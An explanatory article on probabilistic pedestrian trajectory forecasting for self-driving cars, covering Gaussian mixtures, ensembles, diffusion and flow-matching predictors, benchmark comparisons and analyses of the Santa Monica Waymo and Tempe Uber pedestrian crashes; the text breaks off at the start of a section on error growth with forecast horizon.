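# Pedestrian trajectory forecasts with uncertainty for autonomous vehicle collision avoidance, and how they are compared with single-path forecasts

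## Why a car needs a forecast of where a pedestrian will walk

Pedestrian trajectory forecasting estimates where a person on foot will be over the next few seconds, based on how that person has moved so far and on the surroundings. An automated vehicle uses the estimate to choose whether to keep going, slow down, stop or steer around the person. A trajectory is a sequence of positions on the ground at fixed time steps, and the forecast horizon is how far ahead in time the last position lies. Some forecasting programs, called predictors, output one future trajectory, while others output a probability distribution over many. A distribution contains more information, but the rest of the car's software has more to process, and experiments are needed to determine whether it improves the car's driving.

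A car needs a forecast because it cannot avoid every place a pedestrian could reach. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 7.5 m in 2.5 seconds, which is enough to get from almost any pavement into the nearest traffic lane. A car that stayed out of every such place could not drive down an ordinary street. It has to treat some of the pedestrian's possible movements as more likely than others, which is itself a forecast, even if a crude one.

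### From the sensors to the brakes

A common design splits the work into four stages. Detection finds the objects in a single moment's readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and lists each object's size, position and probable type, such as pedestrian. Tracking links the lists from successive moments, so that ten separate sightings become one person's track, a history of positions with a heading and a speed. Prediction uses the most recent part of the track, called the observation window (often 3.2 seconds), and sometimes a map and the positions of other people, to forecast where the person will walk. Planning combines the forecast with the car's route to choose a path and a speed, which go to the steering and the brakes. The stages repeat with new readings many times during a single encounter.

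The predictor therefore works from a track rather than the person. If detection misses a pedestrian, there is nothing to forecast. If the system labels a woman a "vehicle" and half a second later a "bicycle", and tracking fails to connect the two, the predictor receives two separate objects with no history instead of one woman who has been walking steadily for several seconds. Each of these failures occurred in a real crash, described below.

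### One path or a distribution

A deterministic forecast gives one position for each future time step, with no statement of uncertainty. The simplest serious example is the constant-velocity forecast, which assumes that the pedestrian keeps the present speed and direction. Write p(t) for the position now and p(t − Δ) for the position one time step Δ earlier. The velocity is

v = [p(t) − p(t − Δ)] / Δ

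and the forecast for h seconds ahead is

p̂(t + h) = p(t) + h · v.

The formula needs no training data or map, but it needs two observed positions to calculate velocity. If tracking has misplaced either position, the forecast multiplies the error by h/Δ. Neural networks can also produce deterministic forecasts, since "deterministic" describes only the output.

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over future positions or whole trajectories. A predictor may output a formula for the distribution or a set of trajectories sampled from it. Its value is clearest when the future has several modes, meaning qualitatively distinct outcomes such as crossing and waiting.

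Suppose a woman is walking towards the kerb at 1.4 m/s and is 2 m from it, and the strip of road that an approaching car will sweep begins 1 m beyond the kerb. In 2.5 seconds she is equally likely to have stopped at the kerb or to have kept walking, which would put her 1.5 m past the kerb and half a metre inside the strip. The single path that minimises the average squared error puts her at the mean of these two positions, 0.75 m past the kerb. That is a quarter of a metre outside the strip, so a planner that relies on this path drives on, despite a one in two chance that she will be in front of the car. A constant-velocity forecast puts her inside the strip, so a planner that relies on it brakes. But that planner would also brake for every pedestrian who walks up to a kerb and stops, as most do on a busy street. A distribution with one mode at the kerb and another inside the strip avoids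 both mistakes, provided its probabilities are right.

The uncertainty in such a forecast has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the pedestrian's own unpredictability. She may not have decided where to walk yet, and no amount of training data can remove that uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more or better data can reduce it. It is high, for example, when a predictor trained on daytime crossings at marked crosswalks has to forecast the path of someone wheeling a bicycle across a dark four-lane road. How much uncertainty is of each kind depends on the predictor's inputs. A pedestrian's stop at the kerb may look random from her positions alone, but a camera image of her head turning towards the car would have made it fairly predictable.

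### How far ahead the car must look

A forecast has to cover the time the car needs to stop. Suppose the car travels at speed v, the brakes take hold τ seconds after the pedestrian becomes visible, and the car then decelerates at a constant rate a. It stops after τ + v/a seconds, having covered τv + v²/(2a) metres. At unchanged speed, it would have covered that distance in τ + v/(2a) seconds. If the car is less than that many seconds from the pedestrian's path when the pedestrian becomes visible, it will reach the path before it stops.

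The figures below assume a delay of 0.5 seconds. A deceleration of 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) is hard braking, and 3 m/s² is gentle braking that passengers hardly notice.

| Speed | Braking | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Latest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph (7.6 m/s) | 7 m/s² | 1.6 s | 8 m | 1.0 s |
| 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) | 7 m/s² | 2.5 s | 21 m | 1.5 s |
| 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) | 3 m/s² | 5.1 s | 39 m | 2.8 s |
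| 45 mph (20.1 m/s) | 7 m/s² | 3.4 s | 39 m | 1.9 s |
| 45 mph (20.1 m/s) | 3 m/s² | 7.2 s | 78 m | 3.9 s |

At town speeds, a forecast of two or three seconds is enough for an emergency stop, while a comfortable stop needs about five. A car with a short forecast can still avoid people, but only by braking hard and late. A longer forecast lets the car brake more smoothly, but it must then rely on the later seconds of the forecast, which are the least certain.

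### Santa Monica, 2026: almost nothing to forecast from

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo car struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the collision. Five vehicles were queued in the southbound lane as the Waymo car came north at 17 mph. The girl got out of the last vehicle by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She went around the front of that vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car braked and hit her near its front-right headlight, after she had crossed most of the car's width. She reported minor injuries.

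Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo gave no detection time or braking rate there, but the formulas above give a rough estimate. Braking at 7 m/s² from 17 to 6 mph takes 0.7 seconds and 3.6 m. With the half-second delay included, the girl would have come into view about 1.2 seconds and 7.4 m before the impact. On those assumptions, the car needed about half a metre more to stop.

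A predictor can do very little with 1.2 seconds, which is too short to fill a 3.2-second observation window. By the time the track is long enough to show whether the child is running or hesitating, the car must already have decided to brake. A better forecast, whether a single path or a distribution, would not have given the car that half metre, because the right response to a child appearing 7 m ahead is to brake at once, whatever she does next.

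On the same assumptions, however, a car approaching at 15 mph stops in 6.6 m, short of where she was hit. The speed limit was 25 mph at the crash site and 15 mph in the adjacent stretch of the school zone, which ended about 40 feet before it. To slow down there, a planner would have had to allow for a pedestrian no sensor had yet detected, based on the time of day, the school and the queue.

In its defense, Waymo says that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If driver and car brake equally hard, the difference in impact speed means the car braked about 0.3 seconds sooner, which is believable for a computer. But the comparison appears to assume that the driver would also have approached at 17 mph, and the dispute is over whether a careful driver would have been going that fast past that queue. In KQED's *Waymo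 Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, took the company's side on speed. He said that Waymo's cars keep to the limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have hurt the child far more.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened a defect inquiry, PE26001, five days after the crash. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency asked whether the car took enough care, given the school, the drop-off hour and the children nearby. Its account differs from the NTSB's on a point relevant to that question. NHTSA says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB says she passed between vehicles waiting at a stop sign.

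The inquiry still appears to be open. Waymo has replied to a long list of questions from NHTSA, including a request for video of the crash alongside the predicted trajectories of nearby road users, but the public copy of the reply omits the answers. In September 2026, the NTSB still listed only its preliminary account of 3 March, and it has not yet determined a probable cause.

### Tempe, 2018: seconds of tracking and no usable forecast

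In the earlier crash, the car had room to stop. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, more than 100 m from the nearest crosswalk. According to the NTSB's final report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 45 mph, and tracked her until the crash. The car must have been roughly 100 m away when it detected her, and by the table above it could have stopped gently in 78 m. It never slowed for her. Its speed fell to 39 mph only because the system was preparing for a right turn at the next intersection.

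The reason is that the software dropped an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's class. It classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", then generated several possible trajectories from the typical goal of that class and the object's tracking history. For example, it would normally give a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along the lane. When the class changed, the software began a new path from the new goal alone. Fortune (2019) reported from the NTSB's findings that the system first classified Herzberg as a vehicle and then changed its classification several times. With each change, it lost the evidence that she was moving steadily sideways.

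At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around the pedestrian as though she were a stationary obstacle, according to *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI. It dropped that plan when the system next reclassified her. At 1.2 seconds, the system classified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path, as KPBS (2019) reported, and by then it was too late to stop.

Even a correct label might not have fixed the forecast, since, in the NTSB's words, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", meaning people who cross away from a crosswalk. A much cruder constant-velocity forecast, which uses no classes or goals, would probably have worked. From a few of Herzberg's successive positions, it would have predicted a path across the car's lane, as long as she kept walking at much the same pace.

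Uber's software generated more than one path for the pedestrian in Tempe, but none was right, so the crash was not a failure of single-path forecasting. Several trajectories based on wrong assumptions about a pedestrian's goal help a planner no more than one does, and they may look more reassuring. At least 3.9 seconds before the car arrived, when gentle braking would still have been enough, the forecast needed to give appreciable probability to her continuing to walk.

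The NTSB blamed the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone, and beyond that Uber's poor management of safety risks, including the known limits of its software. It did not name the forecast as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's decision to rule out emergency braking where braking could soften a crash but not prevent it. Because of that decision, the car did not brake when its system detected, 1.2 seconds before impact, that a collision was imminent. By the arithmetic used here, hard braking at that point would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 26.

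## How a predictor outputs a distribution instead of one path

Most neural predictors, whether they output one path or a distribution, take in a pedestrian's positions from the observation window, usually eight at intervals of 0.4 seconds, often with velocities and the tracks of nearby people. An encoder condenses this input into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns the list into predictions for twelve future steps, the last 4.8 seconds ahead. In a single-path predictor, the decoder outputs 24 numbers, two coordinates for each step. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. To get a distribution, designers change the last layer, run the network many times, or feed it random numbers.

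### A Gaussian, or several, at each time step

The smallest change is to the last layer. For each future step the network outputs five numbers instead of two: a mean position (μx, μy), two standard deviations σx and σy, and a correlation ρ, which lets the spread lie at an angle to the axes. These define a two-dimensional Gaussian with density

p(x, y) = exp(−q/2) / (2π σx σy √(1 − ρ²))

where

q = (zx² − 2ρ zx zy + zy²) / (1 − ρ²), zx = (x − μx)/σx, zy = (y − μy)/σy.

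The training data contain no correct value for σ, only the place where each person went. The loss is therefore the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to that place:

NLL = q/2 + log(σx σy √(1 − ρ²)) + log 2π.

The first term grows when the error is large compared with the stated spread, and the second grows with the spread itself. In one dimension, leaving out the constant, the loss for a forecast that misses by e is e²/(2σ²) + log σ, which is lowest when σ = |e|. For a miss of 0.5 m, the loss is 10.2 if the stated σ is 0.1 m, −0.2 if it is 0.5 m, and 0.7 if it is 2 m, so the loss penalizes overconfidence much more than vagueness. Over many similar pedestrians, the σ² that minimizes the loss is their average squared error, which is how a network learns the spread without being given measurements of it. Networks trained on NLL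 still often get the spread wrong, as a later section explains.

A single Gaussian fits poorly when a pedestrian may either cross or wait. The woman in the earlier example is equally likely, after 2.5 seconds, to have stopped at the kerb or to be 1.5 m beyond it. If her position varies around each place with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the single Gaussian with the lowest NLL has its mean 0.75 m past the kerb and a σ of 0.78 m. It gives a 25% chance that she is between 0.5 and 1 m past the kerb, when the true chance is under 1%, and a 37% chance that she is in the car's strip, when the true chance is 50%. More training data would not change these figures, because no other single Gaussian has a lower NLL.

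A mixture handles the case properly. The network outputs K Gaussians for each step, with weights πk that add up to 1, and the density is their weighted sum:

p(x, y) = Σk πk N(x, y; μk, Σk).

Here N is the Gaussian density above and Σk is the covariance matrix built from σx, σy and ρ. Placing one component at the kerb and one on the road lowers the average NLL in the one-dimensional example from 1.17 to 0.50.

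One weakness of mixtures is that the designer has to pick K in advance. In *Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction for Urban Driving*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, Mészáros (2026) argues that a preset number can miss modes that depend on the scene. For example, the obvious choices for a car at a roundabout are to enter or to give way, but drivers also differ in whether they slow down first.

A separate mixture for each time step also leaves out which positions belong to the same path. Suppose the forecast gives a 10% chance, at each of twelve steps, that a pedestrian is in the car's way. If all twelve figures reflect the same 10% chance that the pedestrian steps out, the total risk is 10%. A planner that treats the steps as independent calculates 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. Mészáros gives this loss of correlation between steps as one reason such forecasts lead to overcautious driving, and her own predictors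 output distributions over whole trajectories.

### One network run many times, and several networks run once

A network computes σ from weights fitted to limited data. When a pedestrian behaves unlike anyone in the training set, the mean and σ may both be far off, and the five output numbers don't show the error. This uncertainty about the weights is called epistemic. A Bayesian approach averages the forecasts of all the sets of weights that fit the data, each in proportion to its plausibility. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of useful size, so predictors approximate it.

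Monte Carlo dropout is the cheapest to set up. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share p of a network's units or weights at each training step, so that the network does not lean too heavily on any of them. Normally engineers turn it off once training ends. Nayak, Eskandarian and Doerzaph (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation of pedestrian future trajectory using Bayesian approximation*, kept it on. They ran the same observed track through the network N times, with different random weights dropped each time, and collected N trajectories y1 to yN. The forecast is their mean and variance at each step:

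ȳ = (1/N) Σ yn, Var = (1/N) Σ (yn − ȳ)².

The method was used with three kinds of network, one recurrent, one convolutional and one that combines the two. It needs no new layers and no retraining, but each forecast takes N runs of the network.

Nayak and colleagues trained the networks on squared error alone, so their variance leaves out the aleatoric part, which is how far people scatter around the predicted average. It measures only how far that average moves when weights drop out. Squared error pushes every thinned-out version of the network towards the same target, the average of the futures that followed similar pasts. For the woman at the kerb that average is 0.75 m, and if the network has learned it well, the N runs give values such as 0.74, 0.77 and 0.75 m. The variance is then close to zero even though she may be in either of two places 1.5 m apart. The usual Bayesian derivation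 of dropout adds a constant for noise in the data, which their formula omits, but that constant would be the same for a man striding along a pavement as for a child hesitating at a kerb. Giving the network a Gaussian output and training it on NLL, with or without dropout, supplies the missing part.

Deep ensembles combine the two ideas. The designer trains M networks on the same data from different random starting weights, each with a Gaussian output. Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, used three, and merged their means μi and variances σi² into one Gaussian for a robot's planner:

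μ* = (1/M) Σ μi

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σi² + (1/M) Σ (μi − μ*)².

The first sum in σ*² is the average of the spreads that the networks state, and estimates the aleatoric part. The second is the spread between their means, and estimates the epistemic part. Two invented cases show the difference, with three networks predicting how far past the kerb a person will be:

| Case | Outputs of the three networks (m) | Aleatoric variance (m²) | Epistemic variance (m²) | Combined σ (m) |
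|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman walking up to a kerb, a common sight in the data | 0.50 ± 0.70, 0.80 ± 0.80, 0.95 ± 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Person wheeling a bicycle across a dark road, absent from the data | 0.2 ± 0.3, 1.5 ± 0.3, 3.1 ± 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.41 | 1.22 |

In the second case, any one of the networks alone would have given the planner a σ of 0.3 m, which implies high confidence, and only the disagreement between the networks shows that the forecast is close to a guess.

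The disagreement between networks is an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), a study of vehicles, attributes the disagreement to each network settling in a different local optimum. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, and then the epistemic term is too small. With M = 3, the formula gives a value that is a third too low on average, because it measures distances from the mean of the same three outputs. Merging everything into one Gaussian also brings back the kerb problem. If two networks predict that the pedestrian will wait and one predicts crossing, the merged mean is a position that none of them predicted.

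### Noise in the track

The methods described so far treat the observed positions as exact, but the tracker that produces them makes errors. When positions are 0.4 seconds apart, an error of 0.1 m in the latest one shifts a constant-velocity forecast for 4.8 seconds ahead by more than a metre. A better sensor would reduce this uncertainty, but more training data would not.

*Pedestrian Trajectory Forecasting Using Deep Ensembles Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2023) handles sensor noise and prediction together, using an ensemble of encoder-decoder networks that takes noisy measurements as input. The ensemble gave more robust forecasts than other approximate Bayesian methods, and accounting for the measurement noise further improved its accuracy.

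Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, show how to compute that noise. At each observed moment a tracker has several detections that might be the pedestrian. Their method turns the tracker's matching costs into weights wk that sum to 1, and gives each detection a position μk and a covariance Σk that widens as the detector's confidence falls. The input for that moment is then a Gaussian with

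μ = Σk wk μk, Σ = Σk wk Σk + Σk wk (μk − μ)(μk − μ)ᵀ.

This is the ensemble formula with detections in place of networks. The first sum represents uncertainty about each detection's position, and the second represents uncertainty about which detection is the right person. Two equally likely detections 1 m apart contribute a standard deviation of 0.5 m along the line between them. The predictor takes five numbers per observed step instead of two, outputs five per future step, and is trained with a negative log-likelihood loss.

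Clean recorded tracks would not prepare a network for the errors in real tracker output, so Da Silva Martins and colleagues added artificial errors during training that, like real ones, persisted from one moment to the next. A second network, trained on clean tracks, supplied target paths for the first to imitate. On real tracker output from footage of Oxford's town centre and from the VIRAT surveillance dataset, the method improved both the accuracy of the path and the balance between keeping the predicted regions narrow and keeping them reliable.

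The method's covariances are rough. Even a fully confident detection gets a standard deviation as large as the person's bounding box, which is surely too wide. The method also leaves out missed detections and tracks that switch from one person to another. It would not have fixed the fault in Tempe, where the software discarded the tracking history.

### Sampling whole trajectories

Generative samplers take random numbers as an extra input and output one complete trajectory per draw. Together, the draws represent the distribution, whose shape does not have to follow a set formula. Each draw is a continuous path, so its steps connect.

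Trajectron++ (2020) uses a latent variable z, a hidden label with a fixed number of values intended to represent modes such as crossing and waiting. To make a forecast, an encoder reads the past and outputs a probability for each value of z, and a decoder turns each value into its own distribution of futures. The data contain no labels for z, so during training a second encoder also reads the true future and estimates which values of z fit it. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the future from z and penalises differences between the two encoders' probabilities for z.

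A decoder of this kind can learn to ignore z. Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, measured this with a six-valued z and 1,000 test situations in a simulated corridor. With plain training, the model used only two of the six values, and its effective number of modes was 1.84, where 6 would mean equal use of all six. Adding a loss term that rewards informative values of z raised this number to 5.79, and a further penalty on uneven use raised it to 5.90.

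Generative predictors of every kind can lose modes, and Mészáros traces this to the data. Each recorded past has only one recorded future, so training rewards the model for reproducing that future, and nothing in the dataset shows that the same pedestrian might have stopped. She tested two recent predictors of joint motion, AgentFormer and Categorical Traffic Transformer, on recorded encounters in which road users' paths might cross. The models missed modes, and in some cases they failed to predict the correct one even when it had become nearly inevitable.

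Her own predictor, TrajFlow, is a normalizing flow. Such a model passes a draw z0 from a standard Gaussian through a chain of invertible functions that bend it into a trajectory. Because each function is invertible, the model can also run backwards, from a trajectory y to the z0 that would have produced it, and this gives an exact density:

p(y) = p0(F(y)) · |det J(y)|.

Here F is the backward chain, p0 is the standard Gaussian density, and the last factor (the determinant of F's matrix of derivatives) corrects for how much F stretches or squeezes space around y. Diffusion models don't give this density directly. TrajFlow first compresses each trajectory into a few features and learns their density, which is easier, but the density it computes is for the features rather than the trajectory. On two synthetic datasets, where the true distribution is known, TrajFlow captured the full distribution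 better than other leading models. It was only competitive on real recordings, which cannot show whether a model has the whole distribution right.

### Diffusion, flow matching and the leading predictors

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a program adds Gaussian noise to a real future trajectory in, for example, 100 stages, until only noise is left. The network learns to undo one stage at a time, given the pedestrian's past movement. To forecast, it starts from pure noise and applies the learned step repeatedly until it produces a plausible trajectory. Starting from different random noise gives a different trajectory. MID brought this method to pedestrian forecasting in 2022.

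Flow matching is a more direct version. During training the program draws noise Z, takes a real trajectory C and mixes them as

C(t) = (1 − t) Z + t C,

with t between 0 and 1. The point C(t) moves from noise to data along a straight line with velocity C − Z, and the network learns to predict that velocity. A forecast starts at random noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1.

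Both methods run the network many times to produce each sample. *MoFlow* (2025) used 100 steps, then trained a second network to turn noise into a trajectory in one step. The one-step network matched the original's accuracy on basketball players' movements.

SpecFlow (Xu, Han and Zhou, 2026), one of the newest flow-matching predictors, generates a person's future accelerations as a sum of slow and fast waves. It keeps the slower half of the waves, then adds up the accelerations from the last observed state to get velocities and positions. Cutting its 100 steps to 20 left the accuracy unchanged to two decimals and, on the basketball data, reduced the time per scene from 17.6 to 3.7 ms.

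The usual ranking gives each predictor 20 attempts per pedestrian and counts only the one closest to the path the pedestrian took. The table shows this best-of-20 error as an average over the twelve steps (average displacement error, ADE) and at the last step (final displacement error, FDE). ETH/UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset are recordings of pedestrians from above.

| Predictor | Year | ETH/UCY, ADE/FDE (m) | Stanford Drone, ADE/FDE (pixels) |
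|---|---|---|---|
| Social-GAN | 2018 | 0.61/1.21 | 27.23/41.44 |
| MID (diffusion) | 2022 | 0.21/0.38 | 7.61/14.30 |
| LED (faster diffusion) | 2023 | 0.21/0.33 | 8.48/11.66 |
| PPT | 2024 | 0.20/0.31 | 7.03/10.65 |
| MoFlow (flow matching) | 2025 | 0.20/0.32 | 7.50/11.96 |
| IAD (diffusion with predicted intentions) | 2026 | 0.19/0.31 | 6.85/11.22 |
| SpecFlow (flow matching) | 2026 | 0.15/0.22 | 7.38/11.57 |

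SpecFlow leads in all five scenes of ETH/UCY, while IAD and PPT lead on the drone footage. SpecFlow's figures come from a single training run. Between 2022 and early 2026, the average error on ETH/UCY fell by only 2 cm, so SpecFlow's drop of 4 cm is large by recent standards.

SpecFlow's training loss corrects only the trajectory, out of 20, that is nearest to the true path in each example. This teaches the model to spread its trajectories widely, so if five of the 20 cross the road, the chance of crossing is not necessarily 25%. Xu and colleagues say that best-of-20 errors, which score only the closest trajectory, do not measure calibration, or how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Much of the accuracy also comes from the number of attempts. On the basketball data, SpecFlow's final error was 1.32 m with one trajectory and 0.87 m with twenty.

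For the same reason, a single-path predictor cannot be compared fairly with the others in the table. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) reports errors of 0.29/0.51 m on ETH/UCY with one attempt, the lowest in its comparison with eight other methods. That comparison lists Social-STGCNN's 0.44/0.75 m as a one-attempt result, but Xu and colleagues list the same figures as best-of-20, so one of the two labels must be wrong. The Bi-Mamba predictor starts turns in the right direction but then smooths them out, as models that predict a single path tend to do.

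### Goals and heat maps

Much of the uncertainty about a pedestrian's path is about where the person is going, so some predictors forecast the destination first. SpecFlow proposes and scores 20 endpoints, then uses the highest-scoring one to guide all its trajectories. The final error on ETH/UCY was 0.22 m with this stage, 0.26 m without it, and 0.18 m when the true endpoint was supplied. Relying on a single endpoint is risky because if stopping at the kerb scores slightly higher than crossing, all 20 trajectories are guided towards stopping, and only the random noise can still produce a crossing.

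A heat map divides the scene into cells and gives each a probability, so the distribution can have any number of peaks in any shape. *Schrödinger's Cat* (Phan, Wiese and Ommer, 2026) presents GARFIELD, a general motion model that takes a single image and, optionally, some known positions, and can output a 20 × 20 heat map for any object at any moment. Its training loss is NLL on a grid, the negative logarithm of the probability in the cell where the object went.

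Heat maps are attractive because they are fast to compute. The encoder takes 3 ms and each heat map 0.8 ms, while one full set of sampled trajectories from the same model takes 330 ms. But heat maps for separate moments, like Gaussians for separate steps, don't show which position at one moment goes with which position at the next, so independent draws can take one step from the crossing mode and the next from the waiting mode. When Phan and colleagues drew each position independently, given two known positions, the final error was 6% of the image size, against 3% for trajectories drawn whole.

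GARFIELD is still less accurate on pedestrians than specialist models. After extra training on pedestrian data, its final error on the ETH scene was 1.44 m, against 0.83 m for Trajectron++. GARFIELD is a general model trained on 20 million videos of all kinds, and the gap reflects that breadth more than its use of heat maps.

A planner that relies on samples needs many of them. If a pedestrian has a 2% chance of stepping out, 20 independent draws will miss that possibility about two times out of three. The chance of missing it is still 27% with 64 draws and falls to 0.6% with 256. Each batch takes a dozen or more milliseconds, which reduces the time the car has to react.

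### SCOPE: reading the spread from a diffusion model

Xue and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off with SCOPE (Score-Curvature for Online Precision Estimation), which draws a few trajectories and directly computes the spread around each one as a "Gaussian tube".

The idea is easiest to see in one dimension. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus (y − μ)²/(2σ²), and its second derivative is −1/σ². The curvature at the peak therefore gives the spread: a sharp peak means a small σ and a flat one a large σ. A trajectory of twelve steps has 24 coordinates, so the curvature is a 24 × 24 matrix,

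Λ = −∇² log p(y),

evaluated at the predicted trajectory. Its inverse is the covariance matrix of the whole trajectory, including the correlations between steps, and the 2 × 2 blocks along the diagonal give the spread at each moment.

Λ can be computed from a diffusion model because a network that learns to remove noise also learns the gradient of log p, known as the score. Differentiating the score gives the curvature. Computing the full matrix this way at every control step would be too slow, so Xue and colleagues train a small extra network, the precision head, to output Λ. In training, they multiply both the head's matrix and the true curvature by the same random vector and penalise the difference between the results. This needs only one pass of automatic differentiation per vector, and on average it is equivalent to comparing the full matrices.

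To make a forecast, SCOPE first uses its diffusion model, a version of MID whose z takes six values, to assign a probability to each mode. It keeps the three most likely modes, generates one trajectory for each in five denoising steps, and adds the head's tube. It then multiplies the variances at each of the twelve forecast steps by a factor fitted on separate data. The result is a mixture of three Gaussians over whole trajectories, so a predicted path cannot switch modes halfway.

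Calculating the tube from the curvature assumes that the density around each trajectory is roughly Gaussian and that the trajectory lies near the peak. Xue and colleagues tested both assumptions and found that 94.8% of 3,000 curvature matrices had the form that a peak requires. Among those, the predicted trajectory typically lay 1.3 cm from the estimated peak. In a separate test, 93% of the probability belonged to modes with a single peak.

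The main experiment used a simulated Y-shaped corridor with 3, 6, 9 or 12 pedestrians. ORCA, a fixed collision-avoidance rule, moved them towards random goals, and every forecast covered twelve steps, or 4.8 seconds. Each "ensemble" baseline fits a mixture of three Gaussians to 64, 128 or 256 draws from one diffusion model. It is not a deep ensemble, and its spread is aleatoric. The other baseline is a Kalman filter, a standard tracking algorithm, which here puts a widening Gaussian around a constant-velocity path. The table gives the NLL of whole trajectories and the time per forecast with three pedestrians. Lower NLL is better, and negative values are normal when a forecast narrows positions to within centimetres.

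| Forecast | NLL, 3 pedestrians | 6 | 9 | 12 | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 9.9 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 5.0 | not given |
| 64 draws | −53.0 | −31.0 | −20.9 | −20.1 | 26.6 |
| 128 draws | −56.5 | −35.9 | −40.5 | −31.5 | 47.5 |
| 256 draws | −58.0 | −50.4 | −50.8 | −43.6 | 91.8 |
| SCOPE | −61.4 | −52.2 | −56.4 | −60.6 | 12.9 |

SCOPE has the best score at every density and is seven times faster than drawing 256 samples. Its 12.9 ms runtime consists of 12.2 ms for the diffusion model, 0.6 ms for the precision head and less than 0.1 ms for the scaling. With nine pedestrians, drawing 256 samples takes about 200 ms.

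The scores vary a great deal from scene to scene. With six pedestrians, the standard deviations are 12 for SCOPE and 20 for 256 draws, so the gap of 1.8 between their scores means little. The gap of 17 with twelve pedestrians is more convincing. Part of SCOPE's lead comes from the way the experiment turns draws into Gaussians. Sixty-four draws shared among three Gaussians leave about 21 for each, too few to determine a covariance matrix in 24 dimensions. Even 256 draws leave only about 85 for each Gaussian to estimate the matrix's 300 separate numbers.

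Modeling the correlations between steps improved SCOPE's score by about 20 points. A version that treated each step as independent scored between −32.6 and −39.3. The scaling factors helped most in the densest crowd, where the score without them was −49.7.

Xue and colleagues then had a simulated robot drive through the corridor using each forecast, 100 times per crowd size. The robot moved at no more than 0.6 m/s along each axis, and a run succeeded if it reached its goal without a collision or a timeout.

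| Forecast given to the robot | Success, 3 pedestrians | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (people assumed to stand still) | 80% | 72% | 70% | 65% |
| Kalman filter | 96% | 91% | 90% | 85% |
| One diffusion trajectory | 100% | 89% | 85% | 86% |
| Three diffusion trajectories, no spread | 100% | 91% | 85% | 88% |
| 64 draws | 98% | 87% | 82% | 89% |
| 256 draws | 99% | 90% | 83% | 87% |
| SCOPE without scaling | 100% | 94% | 86% | 88% |
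| SCOPE | 100% | 96% | 93% | 92% |

Over all 400 runs, SCOPE succeeded 381 times, the Kalman filter 362, a single diffusion trajectory 360 and 256 draws 359. SCOPE's advantage is probably real, though at any one crowd size its margin over the Kalman filter is small enough to be chance. The 256-draw forecast has a much better NLL than the Kalman filter, but the robot navigates no better with it. The robot plans only 1.6 seconds ahead, when constant velocity is still a good guess, whereas the NLL covers all 4.8 seconds. The simulated pedestrians also keep walking while a forecast is computed, so slower forecasts reach the planner late.

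Xue and colleagues also trained the same precision head directly on NLL, with the trajectories held fixed, and success fell to 91%, 84% and 81% with 6, 9 and 12 pedestrians. When a predicted trajectory is off, NLL training can lower the loss by widening the tube, so the tube includes the model's own errors as well as the pedestrian's variability. In a crowd, these wide tubes overlap and close off routes that are actually free.

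The simulated pedestrians are easier to forecast than real ones. The best of SCOPE's three trajectories was off by 0.07 to 0.12 m on average, which is half to three-quarters of SpecFlow's error on real footage with 20 attempts. In the one test with real human motion, a robot arm reached into a shelf while a person's hand did the same, with 30 trials per method. The arm touched the hand in 10% of trials with SCOPE, 27% with 64 draws, 33% with 128 draws, and 40% with no forecast of the hand. Doubling the draws did not help because the forecasts arrived more slowly.

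SCOPE's tubes do not include epistemic uncertainty. They describe the density that the diffusion model has learned, and Xue and colleagues warn that the tubes may be wrong where training data are sparse. A pedestrian unlike any in the training data can get a narrow tube in the wrong place. Detecting this would require several separately trained diffusion models, as in a deep ensemble, and running three of them in turn would take about 39 ms per forecast.

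## How error and uncertainty grow with the forecast horizon

A predictor can usually locate a pedestrian to within 10 or 20 cm half a second ahead, but only to within metres eight seconds ahead. A car that brakes gently relies on the later part of the forecast, so it matters how fast the uncertainty grows. For a simple model of walking, an exact formula gives this growth.

### A walker with a noisy speed and random accelerations

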